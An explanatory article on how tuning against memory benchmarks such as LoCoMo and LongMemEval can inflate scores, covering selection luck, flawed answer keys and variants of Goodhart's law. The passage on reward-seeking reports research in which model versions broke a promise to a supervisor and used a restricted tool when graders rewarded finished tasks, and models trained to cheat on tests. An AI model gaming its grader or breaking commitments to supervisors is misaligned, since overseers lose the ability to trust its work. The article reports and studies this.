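# Goodhart's law and memory benchmarks for AI assistants: when optimising for a fixed test stops improving memory

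## What is a memory benchmark, and how does an assistant come to be optimised for one?

Many AI assistants have a memory system, which stores information from past conversations and retrieves it when a later one calls for it. A memory benchmark is a fixed set of conversations and questions that developers use to score and compare these systems. The two dominant public benchmarks are LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, and vendors now report high scores on them. On its page *AI Memory Benchmarks* (2026), Mem0, a company that sells a memory system, reports that its own product scores 92.5% on LoCoMo and 94.4% on LongMemEval. It is hard to tell how far such scores reflect better memory, because developers often tune their systems on the same questions that their published scores are based on.

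### Write, retrieve, use

Suppose a user tells an assistant in March that they are vegetarian and avoid dairy. In June, while asking for help with a packing list, they mention that they have started eating fish. In September they ask for a dinner recipe. A good recipe may now include fish but must still leave out dairy. The March part of this example comes from *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), where an assistant without memory suggests chicken.

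Responding correctly in September takes three steps, the first of which is writing facts to memory. In the Mem0 system, a language model reads each new pair of messages, along with a summary of the conversation and the previous ten messages, and extracts facts that look worth keeping. The system then retrieves the ten most similar stored memories, and the model chooses one of four operations: add the new fact, update an old memory, delete one, or do nothing. In June, the model should update the old memory. If it adds the new fact instead, the store holds both "vegetarian" and "eats fish", and the error goes unnoticed until September.

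The system then retrieves entries relevant to the request from its store, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A request for a recipe lies close to a plain statement about diet but may lie far from a remark about fish in the middle of a packing list. Searching stored text and giving the results to a model before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

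The last step, in which the model uses what it has received, can fail even when the first two have worked. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on facts from earlier episodes. When a fact had changed and the system searched by embeddings, the agents acted on a correctly retrieved value only 55% of the time. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which calls the three steps indexing, retrieval and reading, reports a similar result. Even when GPT-4o was given exactly the relevant sessions, its accuracy varied by about ten points depending on the layout of the text and the instructions for reading it. A single score for final answers combines the effects of all three steps.

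### LoCoMo

Adyasha Maharana and colleagues built LoCoMo by giving pairs of language-model agents a persona and a timeline of life events each, then having them chat over many sessions. Human annotators checked the conversations for consistency. The speakers are two simulated friends, so no assistant appears in the conversations.

Published descriptions of LoCoMo disagree about its size because the first release had 50 conversations and the final version has ten. The original 50 averaged around 300 turns and 9,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). The team kept only the longest for the final version, as adymaharana explained in a note on the project's code repository. According to *MemFit* (2026), these ten span 19 to 32 sessions each and 5,882 turns in total. Their reported average length still varies, from 16,000 tokens in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization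 for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) to 26,000 in Chhikara and colleagues' paper. A conversation of either length fits easily into the input of a current model, so memory systems can be compared with a full-context baseline, in which the model receives the whole history and uses no memory system.

Developers usually score 1,540 of the 1,986 questions, which are sorted by type. *ContextFact* (2026) counts 841 single-hop questions among the 1,540, so more than half of the usual score depends on finding one fact per question. The rest are 321 temporal questions about dates and order, 282 multi-hop questions that combine several pieces of evidence, and 96 open-domain questions that also need background knowledge.

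Every scored question in LoCoMo has a reference answer, though *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of the 1,540. Earlier work marked answers by word overlap with the reference. Chhikara and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can still score well this way, because if the reference has Alice born in March and the system answers July, most of the words still match. They added an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the system's answer and marks the answer right or wrong. This became the normal way to score LoCoMo, and the choice of judge has barely changed since. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (November 2026), the recent GPT-6 Luna builds the memories and answers the questions, while the judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Keeping an old judge makes it easier to compare new results with older ones, but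 it also gives developers years to learn which answers that judge accepts.

The remaining 446 questions are adversarial. They ask for information that the conversation does not contain, and the system should recognise this. Almost nobody includes them in the score. Chhikara and colleagues left them out because they lacked usable reference answers, and *Memori* (2026) leaves them out to stay comparable with other published results, including those of Chhikara and colleagues. *MemForest* (2026) found the omission written into the public test code of both Mem0 and EverMemOS, another memory system, and then scored the omitted questions separately under a strict prompt. Mem0 got between 14% and 22% of them right, depending on the underlying model. The stricter prompt makes the test harder, so these figures should not be compared with the usual LoCoMo scores. They do suggest that the standard subset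 of 1,540 questions hides a real failing, since it does not penalise an assistant for inventing an answer about a user's past when the conversation contains none.

### LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues designed LongMemEval around chats between a user and an assistant. They began with 164 attributes of a user's life, such as occupation or belongings, and had a language model write background paragraphs and propose questions. Human experts filtered and rewrote all the questions, then broke each answer into evidence statements. Two language models, one playing the user, worked each statement into a chat about some other task. The simulated user was meant to convey the evidence indirectly, for example by asking for help with car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The team edited these evidence sessions by hand, placed them among unrelated chats, some simulated and some from public collections,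 and gave every session a date.

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history. In the commonly used version, LongMemEval-S, each history has about 115,000 tokens spread over about 48 sessions. A longer version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens per question. The counts below come from *ContextFact* and the examples from Wu and colleagues.

| Question type | Number | Example |
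|---|---|---|
| Fact stated by the user | 70 | The length of the user's commute |
| Fact stated by the assistant | 56 | A restaurant in Rome that the assistant had recommended |
| User preference | 30 | Photography accessories, for a user who owns a Sony camera |
| Several sessions combined | 133 | How many musical instruments the user owns |
| Time | 133 | Months since the user last visited a museum with a friend |
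| Updated fact | 78 | The latest family trip, first Hawaii and later Paris |

Thirty of the 500 questions rest on a false premise, such as a question about the fish in a tank that the user never mentioned. Developers do score abstention on this benchmark. GPT-4o judges the answers, and it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time in the benchmark team's own check.

LongMemEval was hard when it appeared. In August 2024, human annotators typed shortened histories into ChatGPT, session by session, and asked 97 of the questions in a new chat. ChatGPT running on GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-4o when the whole shortened history was in its input. With the full 115,000-token histories in its input, GPT-4o scored 61%. Mem0 scored 94.4% two years later, but the models that write the answers had also improved, and a better model raises the score of any memory system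 that uses it.

In both benchmarks, the system processes conversations it took no part in. Researchers call this fixed-transcript evaluation, as opposed to interactive evaluation, where the system holds the conversations itself, usually with a simulated user.

### How little the questions ask about change

These benchmarks mostly don't test things like the fish in the June conversation. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) counted how many earlier sessions a system needs to answer each question. It needs no more than two for 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's, and the averages are 1.3 and 1.9 sessions respectively.

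They also counted how often stored information changes, or the user withdraws it, before the question is asked. The average for LoCoMo is zero. LongMemEval's 78 update questions involve changes that span no more than two sessions. Memora, a benchmark that Uddin and colleagues built in response, simulates up to three months of use. At that length, a question draws on 28 sessions on average, with about 15 updates or deletions across them.

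The Memora team has an interest in making the older tests look limited, but anyone can repeat these counts because the data is public. The counts also fit what Wu and colleagues wrote about their own benchmark, that most questions need more than one session and none needs more than six. Genies, the company behind Memora, writes in *When Memory Spans Months* that an assistant can therefore score well and still recommend a restaurant that the user swore off weeks ago.

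### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, first stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Central bankers had found stable statistical relations between the money supply and other parts of the economy and had tried to use them to guide policy, but the relations then broke down. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same conclusion about social statistics in the 1970s. One of his examples was school tests, whose scores become a worse measure of what pupils know once they become the goal of teaching. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

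A memory benchmark score is a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of the one they want. Strathern's wording is too absolute for this case, because a team that works hard on LoCoMo may well build a system that remembers better, just as pupils who practise for an exam usually learn something. The law describes a tendency, and its strength for memory benchmarks has to be measured.

People also often apply Goodhart's law to problems it doesn't cover. LoCoMo contained no updates to facts when it was released, so its failure to test changing facts is a design flaw that predates any tuning. Goodhart's law concerns what optimisation adds to such flaws, which is that scores rise while the underlying ability stays the same or improves more slowly. When a system scores 90% on LoCoMo but does badly on Memora, the most likely explanation may be that Memora is harder. The low score alone is not evidence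 that anyone overfitted to LoCoMo.

### How a benchmark becomes a target

None of the usual ways of optimising an assistant for a benchmark requires bad faith. The most direct is to work from a list of wrong answers. A developer runs the 1,540 questions, notices that the system answered "last week" where the reference answer gives a date, adds an instruction to convert relative dates, and runs the questions again. The change may help every user, or it may only match the format of the reference answers. Outsiders rarely see this work, because a paper describes the finished system and not the errors that prompted changes to it.

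*MemFit* is unusually open about a related choice. Its developers tested it on three benchmarks, but only LongMemEval dates its questions. For that benchmark alone, the system shows the model how long before the question each excerpt was written ("10 days before the current date") and works out in advance what phrases such as "two weeks ago" refer to. This is a sensible feature, because a real assistant knows today's date. But 133 of LongMemEval's 500 questions depend on time, and any gain from the feature on those questions counts as test-specific until someone shows the same benefit elsewhere. Nothing suggests that the developers added the feature after studying failed questions.

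A second route is to search over settings and prompts, including how much text to store per entry, what to search by, how many entries to retrieve, and how to word the instructions. Wu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of stored unit and search key on the longer version of LongMemEval, each with two retrieval depths and three answering models, for a total of 72 accuracy figures. When GPT-4o answered and the stored unit was a single exchange, accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 72.0%. This comparison is right for a study of design choices, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses it to choose a system and then reports that system's score on the same questions used to choose it.

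Choices outside the memory system also affect its score. Mem0 attributes most of the disagreement between published LoCoMo scores to the judge, the model that writes the answers, and whether another step reorders the retrieved passages before the model reads them. ByteRover, a competitor, measured 66.9% for Mem0, which reports 92.5% for itself. It measured 75.1% for another vendor, Zep, which reports 94.7%. Mem0 replies that 66.9% matches an older version of its algorithm, which may be true but would not explain the gap for Zep.

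Developers can also train on benchmark material directly. Some memory systems now learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and receives a reward for correct answers. This training requires long conversations with questions attached. Few public sets exist, so developers may be tempted to use the benchmarks. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) justifies a mixed training curriculum on the grounds that LoCoMo and LongMemEval test complementary skills. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization*, by contrast, keeps every LoCoMo conversation and question out of training and uses the benchmark only for the final test. Holding out a few of LoCoMo's ten conversations offers limited protection, because they share their method of construction, question types and judge with the ones used for training.

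Selective publication can raise a reported score without any change to the system. Language models' answers and judges' verdicts vary somewhat from run to run, so the best of several runs will usually score above the average. To account for this, Chhikara and colleagues ran each method ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation, but many vendors publish a single number. According to Mem0, ByteRover has published two LoCoMo scores for itself, 92.2% and 96.1%, in different places. The difference could come from choosing among runs or from using different versions or settings, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

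The last route is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because both benchmarks are on the public web with their answers and companies collect web text in bulk to train models. A model trained on LoCoMo could answer some questions about the benchmark's invented friends even with an empty memory store. Firm evidence of contamination is scarce, and accusations are easier to find. Fortune (2026) reports claims from April 2025 that Meta had trained a model on test sets, which a Meta executive flatly denied. Those claims concerned the model's general results, not its memory.

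### Tests that developers build themselves

Several developers, dissatisfied with the two public benchmarks, have written their own. Microsoft's *An open-source benchmark that measures what memory does for AI agents* criticises most existing benchmarks as retrieval tests and introduces STATE-Bench, which checks whether an agent completes tasks such as customer-support requests. Mem0's DolphinBench has 600 tests based on three people's simulated histories, each about 500,000 tokens long. The agent must act in imitation apps such as email. Mem0 verified that each test succeeds with the relevant history and fails without it, which is a better safeguard than either older benchmark offers. The leading entry, which scores 70.67%, uses Mem0.

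Letta, which makes software for agents with memory, has built more than one memory benchmark. Its *Benchmark information* describes an earlier test of reading, writing and updating memories, which uses fictional facts so that a model cannot answer from its training. A separate Letta evaluation found that GLM-5.2, which does well on coding benchmarks, was among the weakest models at generating memories, which is a reason to test the writing step separately. Letta's newer FrontierMemory compares agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. In October, a headline in ClawBeat's *Five AI agent harnesses took the same memory test* (2026) described the results as not "even close".

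Meta's is the most closed of these cases. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's October announcement of a new model, advertises an "Active Memory" that keeps track of what matters to the user. Meta's chart puts the model at 85.6 on MemoryBench, the company's internal test, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 81.4, according to *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article on The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. Meta's description of the test does not give the number of questions. Because the questions are private, rival models are unlikely to have trained on them, but Meta, which reports the scores, is also the only company that can tune a system on the test.

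## Why can a score rise when memory has not improved?

Suppose a developer spends a month tuning a memory system on LongMemEval, using the same model throughout to write the answers, and the score climbs from 80% to 86%. Some of those six points may come from better memory, meaning that the system now finds or updates facts it used to miss and a user would notice the difference. Some may be test-specific gain, which depends on features of this one benchmark, such as its mix of question types or the phrasing its judge accepts. And some is probably luck in selection. The developer tried many versions and kept the one with the highest score, and the winner of such a contest tends to be a version that happened to suit these 500 questions. In short:

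observed gain = better memory + test-specific gain + luck in selection

A single score gives only the sum of several effects, any of which can be negative. A real improvement in memory can therefore go unnoticed if bad luck lowers the better version's score.

Fresh questions help to separate the parts. If someone wrote another 500 questions by LongMemEval's own method, the gain from luck would disappear on average, because the new questions were not used to choose the winner. Most of the test-specific gain would remain, because the new questions would have the same types and the same judge. The exception is the gain from memorised answers, which stop helping when the questions change. Finding the rest of the test-specific gain requires a differently built test or observation of real users.

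### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe a goal directly and so selects whatever scores above a threshold on a metric. For memory benchmarks, the goal is an assistant that remembers well for its users, and the metric is the benchmark score. The paper distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between the goal and the metric.

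*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the metric is inexact. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so the top scorer probably has both high quality and a lot of noise in its favour, and its true quality is lower than its score suggests. A developer who tests fifty prompts on LongMemEval and keeps the best one gets this effect. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. It may also be the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule, which here means adjusting a top score towards the average.

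*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system so far beyond the usual range that the metric and the goal no longer move together. Among ordinary memory systems, for example, those that store more facts will tend to remember better and also to score better on LoCoMo. The highest-scoring policy may then be never to delete anything, which lowers a LoCoMo score very little because the benchmark's facts don't change. After a year of real use, such a system would hold many outdated entries, such as "vegetarian" alongside "eats fish". Manheim and Garrabrant call this "model insufficiency", because "more is better" was a fair approximation for the systems people had observed but left out a factor that matters at the extreme. They distinguish it from a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design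 limit.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that bypasses the goal. The paper's plainest example is a teacher who alters pupils' test scores. The equivalent in memory testing is to use a more lenient judge, which gives the same answers a higher mark. In another of the paper's examples, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which can raise scores on two tests while weakening the correlation between them. A developer does something similar by telling the answering model to copy the date format of the reference answers, which raises the score without changing the memory store or the search.

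*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. A company buying a memory system wants one that remembers well, and may choose by published LoCoMo scores. A vendor wants the sale, and could train its answering model on LoCoMo's conversations to raise its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases in which an incentive backfires "cobra effects", after the (possibly invented) story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Adversarial Goodhart needs no new statistical mechanism, because the vendor can exploit the other three on purpose.

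Luck in selection corresponds to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, while the other variants mostly produce test-specific gain. The match is imperfect because the "noise" in the regressional model also includes the gap between what LoCoMo tests and what users need, and fresh LoCoMo questions would not remove that gap.

The harm that selection can do depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric that equals the goal plus an error. It finds only a very weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough, with a thicker tail than the goal has, then a higher metric goes with a worse result among the top scorers. Sampling luck on a benchmark produces errors that are close to normal, because a score averages hundreds of answers. This luck makes a system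 look better than it is, but it doesn't by itself make a longer search pick a worse system on average. Test-specific gains could make a longer search pick a worse system, because one instruction that satisfies the judge on a whole class of questions can add several points at once.

### How much of a gain can be luck?

Take 50 variants of a memory system that all have a true accuracy of 80%, so that none is better than any other, and score each on 500 questions. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is

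√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

The largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring variant should therefore score about 84%, four points above its true score. Running it again on the same questions will not reveal the error, because the error comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. Repeated runs like those Chhikara and colleagues report average out only the randomness of the models and the judge.

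This calculation assumes that the variants fail independently, but real variants share most of their code and usually the same models, so they get many of the same questions wrong. Suppose their errors correlate at 0.75. At 80% accuracy, two variants would then be both right or both wrong on 92% of questions, compared with 68% if they were independent. Three quarters of the variance would move all fifty scores together and not affect which one wins. The remaining quarter gives half the original standard error, so the expected inflation falls to about two points.

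| Variants tried | Inflation of the best score, independent errors | Inflation, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |

These inputs are illustrative, and the assumption that all variants are equally good is the least realistic of them. The settings that Wu and colleagues compared on LongMemEval differed by up to 30 points, far more than luck could produce. For variants of unequal quality, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of an apparent lead is real. When quality and noise are both normally distributed:

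real share of a lead = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the true scores of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of three points, and the noise is 1.8 points, about 74% of a variant's lead over the average is real. If the standard deviation of the true scores is only one point, the share falls to 24%, and a variant that scores four points above the average is probably about one point better. Luck therefore distorts the choice most late in a project, when the developer has already found the large improvements and the remaining variants are nearly equally good.

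### Why LoCoMo's 1,540 questions count for fewer

LoCoMo's 1,540 questions come from ten conversations, about 154 from each, and results within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. If a system confuses two of a speaker's relatives when it writes its memories, it may get every question about that family wrong. The standard error at 80% accuracy is therefore probably larger than the 1.0 point it would be if the questions were independent.

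Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, written ρ, which measures how much more alike two results from the same group are than two results from different groups. With m questions per conversation, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even for an assumed ρ of 0.02, which is close to no correlation at all, the factor is

1 + 153 × 0.02 = 4.06.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it doubles to about 2.1 points. LoCoMo is then only as informative as roughly 380 independent questions, fewer than LongMemEval has. The value of 0.02 is again illustrative. The actual value would have to come from per-conversation results and would differ between systems.

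Part of this error cancels when a developer compares variants on LoCoMo, since a difficult conversation lowers every variant's score. The rest remains because some variants suit certain conversations better than others do. LoCoMo has only ten conversations, so two or three could decide which variant wins. More questions about the same ten conversations would do little to help.

### Reward models, where researchers have measured the effect

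Some of the most precise measurements of Goodhart's law in AI come from outside memory research, in the training of chatbots on human preferences. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise the chatbot to score highly on that model. The reward model is a proxy for human preferences, and optimising too hard for its score can produce answers that people like less.

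Checking this with real people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised against the small models and used the gold model to measure how "true" quality changed.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one, while in reinforcement learning the chatbot itself changes. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score continued to climb. The curves have a simple form:

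best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far optimisation has moved the chatbot's answers from where they started. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the initial benefit, and β describes how fast over-optimisation reduces it. By these formulas, the gain from best-of-n is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning is largest where log d = α/β − 1.

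Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions at n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the harm. A larger chatbot gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The team attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which heavy optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Regressional noise could not explain the fall, because under their formula for such noise the expected gold score always rises with the proxy.

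Those experiments used GPT-3 models and are now four years old, but later work has found much the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the chatbots' tendency to write long answers did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so closing one known loophole does not always solve the problem.

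Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted divergence, which stands for the optimisation effort. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further true gain, and data raises that ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases √log M by only about 40%. The predicted dependence on data fitted their experiments closely, though with noisy labels and the smallest reward model a plain log M fitted slightly better. They liken the whole process to choosing among random draws with the help of noisy comparisons, which is close to the situation of the developer with fifty variants.

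These curves suggest what could happen on a memory benchmark, but not how much optimisation it would take. LoCoMo's judge sees a reference answer, so a persuasive wrong answer should be less likely to score well than it would with a reward model. A developer who edits prompts by hand also applies far less optimisation pressure than reinforcement learning does. The comparison is closest for memory systems trained by reinforcement learning with a judge's verdict as the reward. To plot Gao and colleagues' curve for such a system, a researcher would need a gold-standard measure of how well it remembers for users, and existing benchmarks are a poor substitute.

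### Models that learn to please the grader

Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. More recent models can reason about how they will be scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether such reasoning affects what models do. They define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes is rewarded by its grader, which is whatever process scores its output.

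Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to satisfy the grader and a model that tries to satisfy the user behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. To distinguish them, researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in code while users or developers prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy used the first style than the second copy did. It is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the preference of users or developers.

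The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, without safety training. The grader gap tended to widen during training, while the influence of other authorities relative to each other changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives an example with higher stakes than coding style. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that they reward honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

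The team checked the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

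None of these experiments involved memory, and the o3 versions were not the product that OpenAI released. They matter here because developers train some memory systems by reinforcement learning, and such a system might learn to store the facts a judge is likely to ask about instead of facts that only a user would miss. Højmark and colleagues make this more plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. A high benchmark score would not be evidence against it, because a model that optimises for the grader should do well whenever a grader is present.

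### Older benchmarks survived years of reuse

The best-known tests in machine learning stayed useful for a surprisingly long time, although this theory might lead one to expect any popular public test to lose its value quickly. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarises the fear that researchers gradually overfit to a benchmark until its scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. Hardt points out that statisticians wanted test sets locked away, and that the benchmarks still guided real progress even though practitioners did the opposite.

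In the best-known check, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They took new images from the same sources and copied the original labelling procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

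Recht and colleagues point out that models can score lower on a new test set for three reasons, only one of which is overfitting to the old test. Years of tuning may have inflated the old scores (the adaptivity gap), the new images may be systematically harder (the distribution gap), or the new sample may be unlucky (the generalization gap). With 10,000 new ImageNet images, bad luck could account for about one point. To tell the other two apart, they compared older and newer models. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have fallen furthest, since they had the most tuning behind them, but the better models mostly fell less. The ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

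Harder images were a more likely cause of the lower accuracy on the new ImageNet test set than tuning to the original one. When the team chose images that more of the human labellers had recognised, average accuracy rose by 14 points, although all the images came from the same pool and had correct labels. The team still could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's original score by the same amount.

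Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. Also in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores across 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. The scores usually matched closely, even though some competitions had received tens of thousands of submissions. Where the best entries showed signs of overfitting, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

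Most of the exceptions had a faulty split or a very small test set. One competition had only 90 public test examples. Another had about 4,000 in total, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting when a test set is reused.

### Why similar models overfit less

Statistical theory allows much worse results than these. If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores and test them all on n examples, the error grows only as √(log k / n). If they use earlier scores to design later models, the inflation can grow as fast as √(k/n). With 50 models and 500 examples, the second expression is three to four times the first, and the ratio increases with the number of models.

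*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for why reusing a test set causes much less overfitting in practice than in the worst case: researchers rarely test anything very different from what they tested before. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Testing a new model that fails on the same images as the last one adds little chance of getting a higher score by luck.

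ImageNet's 50,000 test images already gave good protection against misleading scores. By a standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models chosen in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the truth. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. Models also agreed more often than chance would predict during an automated search for CIFAR-10 models, where each choice could depend on earlier results. In both cases the figures imply that models' errors correlate at about 0.6, which would put the inflation in the example of fifty memory systems at roughly 2.5 points. Another possible explanation, besides similarity, is that researchers follow an informal version of the Ladder, a rule that limits how much feedback they get from a test.

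### Which of these conditions do memory benchmarks meet?

Of these conditions, memory benchmarks are most likely to meet similarity. Variants from one developer differ in a prompt or a setting, and rival products often rely on the same few language models. Developers could easily check this by publishing their results for each question. But similarity protects only against luck. If every leading system has learned to write dates in a format that LongMemEval's judge is more likely to mark correct, their results will be even more similar, and all of them will have the same test-specific gain.

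Memory benchmarks are much smaller, and neither LongMemEval nor LoCoMo comes near 10,000 examples. LongMemEval has one hundredth as many questions as ImageNet had test images, so its sampling error is about ten times as large at equal accuracy. LoCoMo has only ten conversations, not many more than the seven people in the Kaggle competition.

Developers of memory systems can also read every question, reference answer and judge's verdict in LoCoMo, whereas Kaggle competitors received only a score for each entry. Public answers alone don't ruin a benchmark. ImageNet's researchers had the answers to their test images too, but they also had a large separate set of images to train on, and an image classifier has few places to write a rule by hand. LoCoMo and LongMemEval have no training set, and a memory system contains pages of plain English instructions, where a developer can add rules in an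 afternoon.

The size of the improvements matters as well. The ImageNet models in Recht and colleagues' comparison ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, so a few points of inflation could not have changed the overall trend. Early gains on memory benchmarks were similarly large, but the scores that leading vendors now report for themselves on LoCoMo lie between about 92% and 96%. Luck inflates scores less near the top of the scale. On 500 questions, the best of fifty independent variants would look about 2.4 points too good at a true accuracy of 94%, compared with four points at 80%. But the differences between the leading products are now about that size too, so the ImageNet evidence offers little reassurance about who is ahead.

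It provides even less evidence about test-specific gain. Kaggle's private examples normally came from the same source as the public ones, so a competitor who had learned a quirk of the data would have scored equally well on both.

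## What weaknesses in the tests does tuning exploit?

A developer who works through the failed questions in LoCoMo or LongMemEval also learns the test's quirks, intentionally or not. Some of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong, and its usual judge is lenient with vague answers. Developers can also choose what counts as success, which alone can change a score by tens of points.

### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key

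Among LoCoMo's 1,540 scored questions, penfieldlabs found 99 errors. Some reference answers contain facts that aren't in the conversation. One is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty" and the image caption reads "a red sports car". The model name occurs only in a search term that annotators used to find a stock photo, and no memory system receives that field. Other reference answers have the wrong date. For example, a speaker mentions "last Saturday" on a Thursday, but the answer key gives the Sunday. Another 24 of the errors are questions that attribute a remark to the wrong speaker.

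A system with perfect memory would disagree with the key on all 99 questions, so it should score no more than 1,441 out of 1,540, or 93.6%. One of the auditors has disclosed working on a competing memory project, which is a reason to check the count. Anyone can do this, because the audit lists every error and includes the scripts. In *LazyMem*, a second group (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 314 questions from the last two of LoCoMo's ten conversations and found 19 with faulty reference answers. That is 6.1%, compared with 6.4% in the audit.

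Some published scores are above this ceiling. ByteRover's higher figure for itself, 96.1%, amounts to about 1,480 correct answers, so it must have been marked correct on at least 39 of the 99 faulty questions. That could have happened innocently, if the judge accepted a correct date where the key gave the day after, or if some of the 99 errors are open to argument. But near the top of the scale, a developer who keeps adjusting a system until its answers match the key is mostly teaching it the key's mistakes. For example, a rule that turned "last Saturday" into a Sunday would raise the score and make the assistant worse, though nobody has shown that a vendor added such a rule.

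The errors also matter for scores below the ceiling, because the leading products' scores differ by less than the share of faulty questions. For comparison, a 2021 study by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, cited by penfieldlabs, found label errors in an average of 3.3% of examples across ten widely used machine-learning datasets.

### A judge that accepts vague answers

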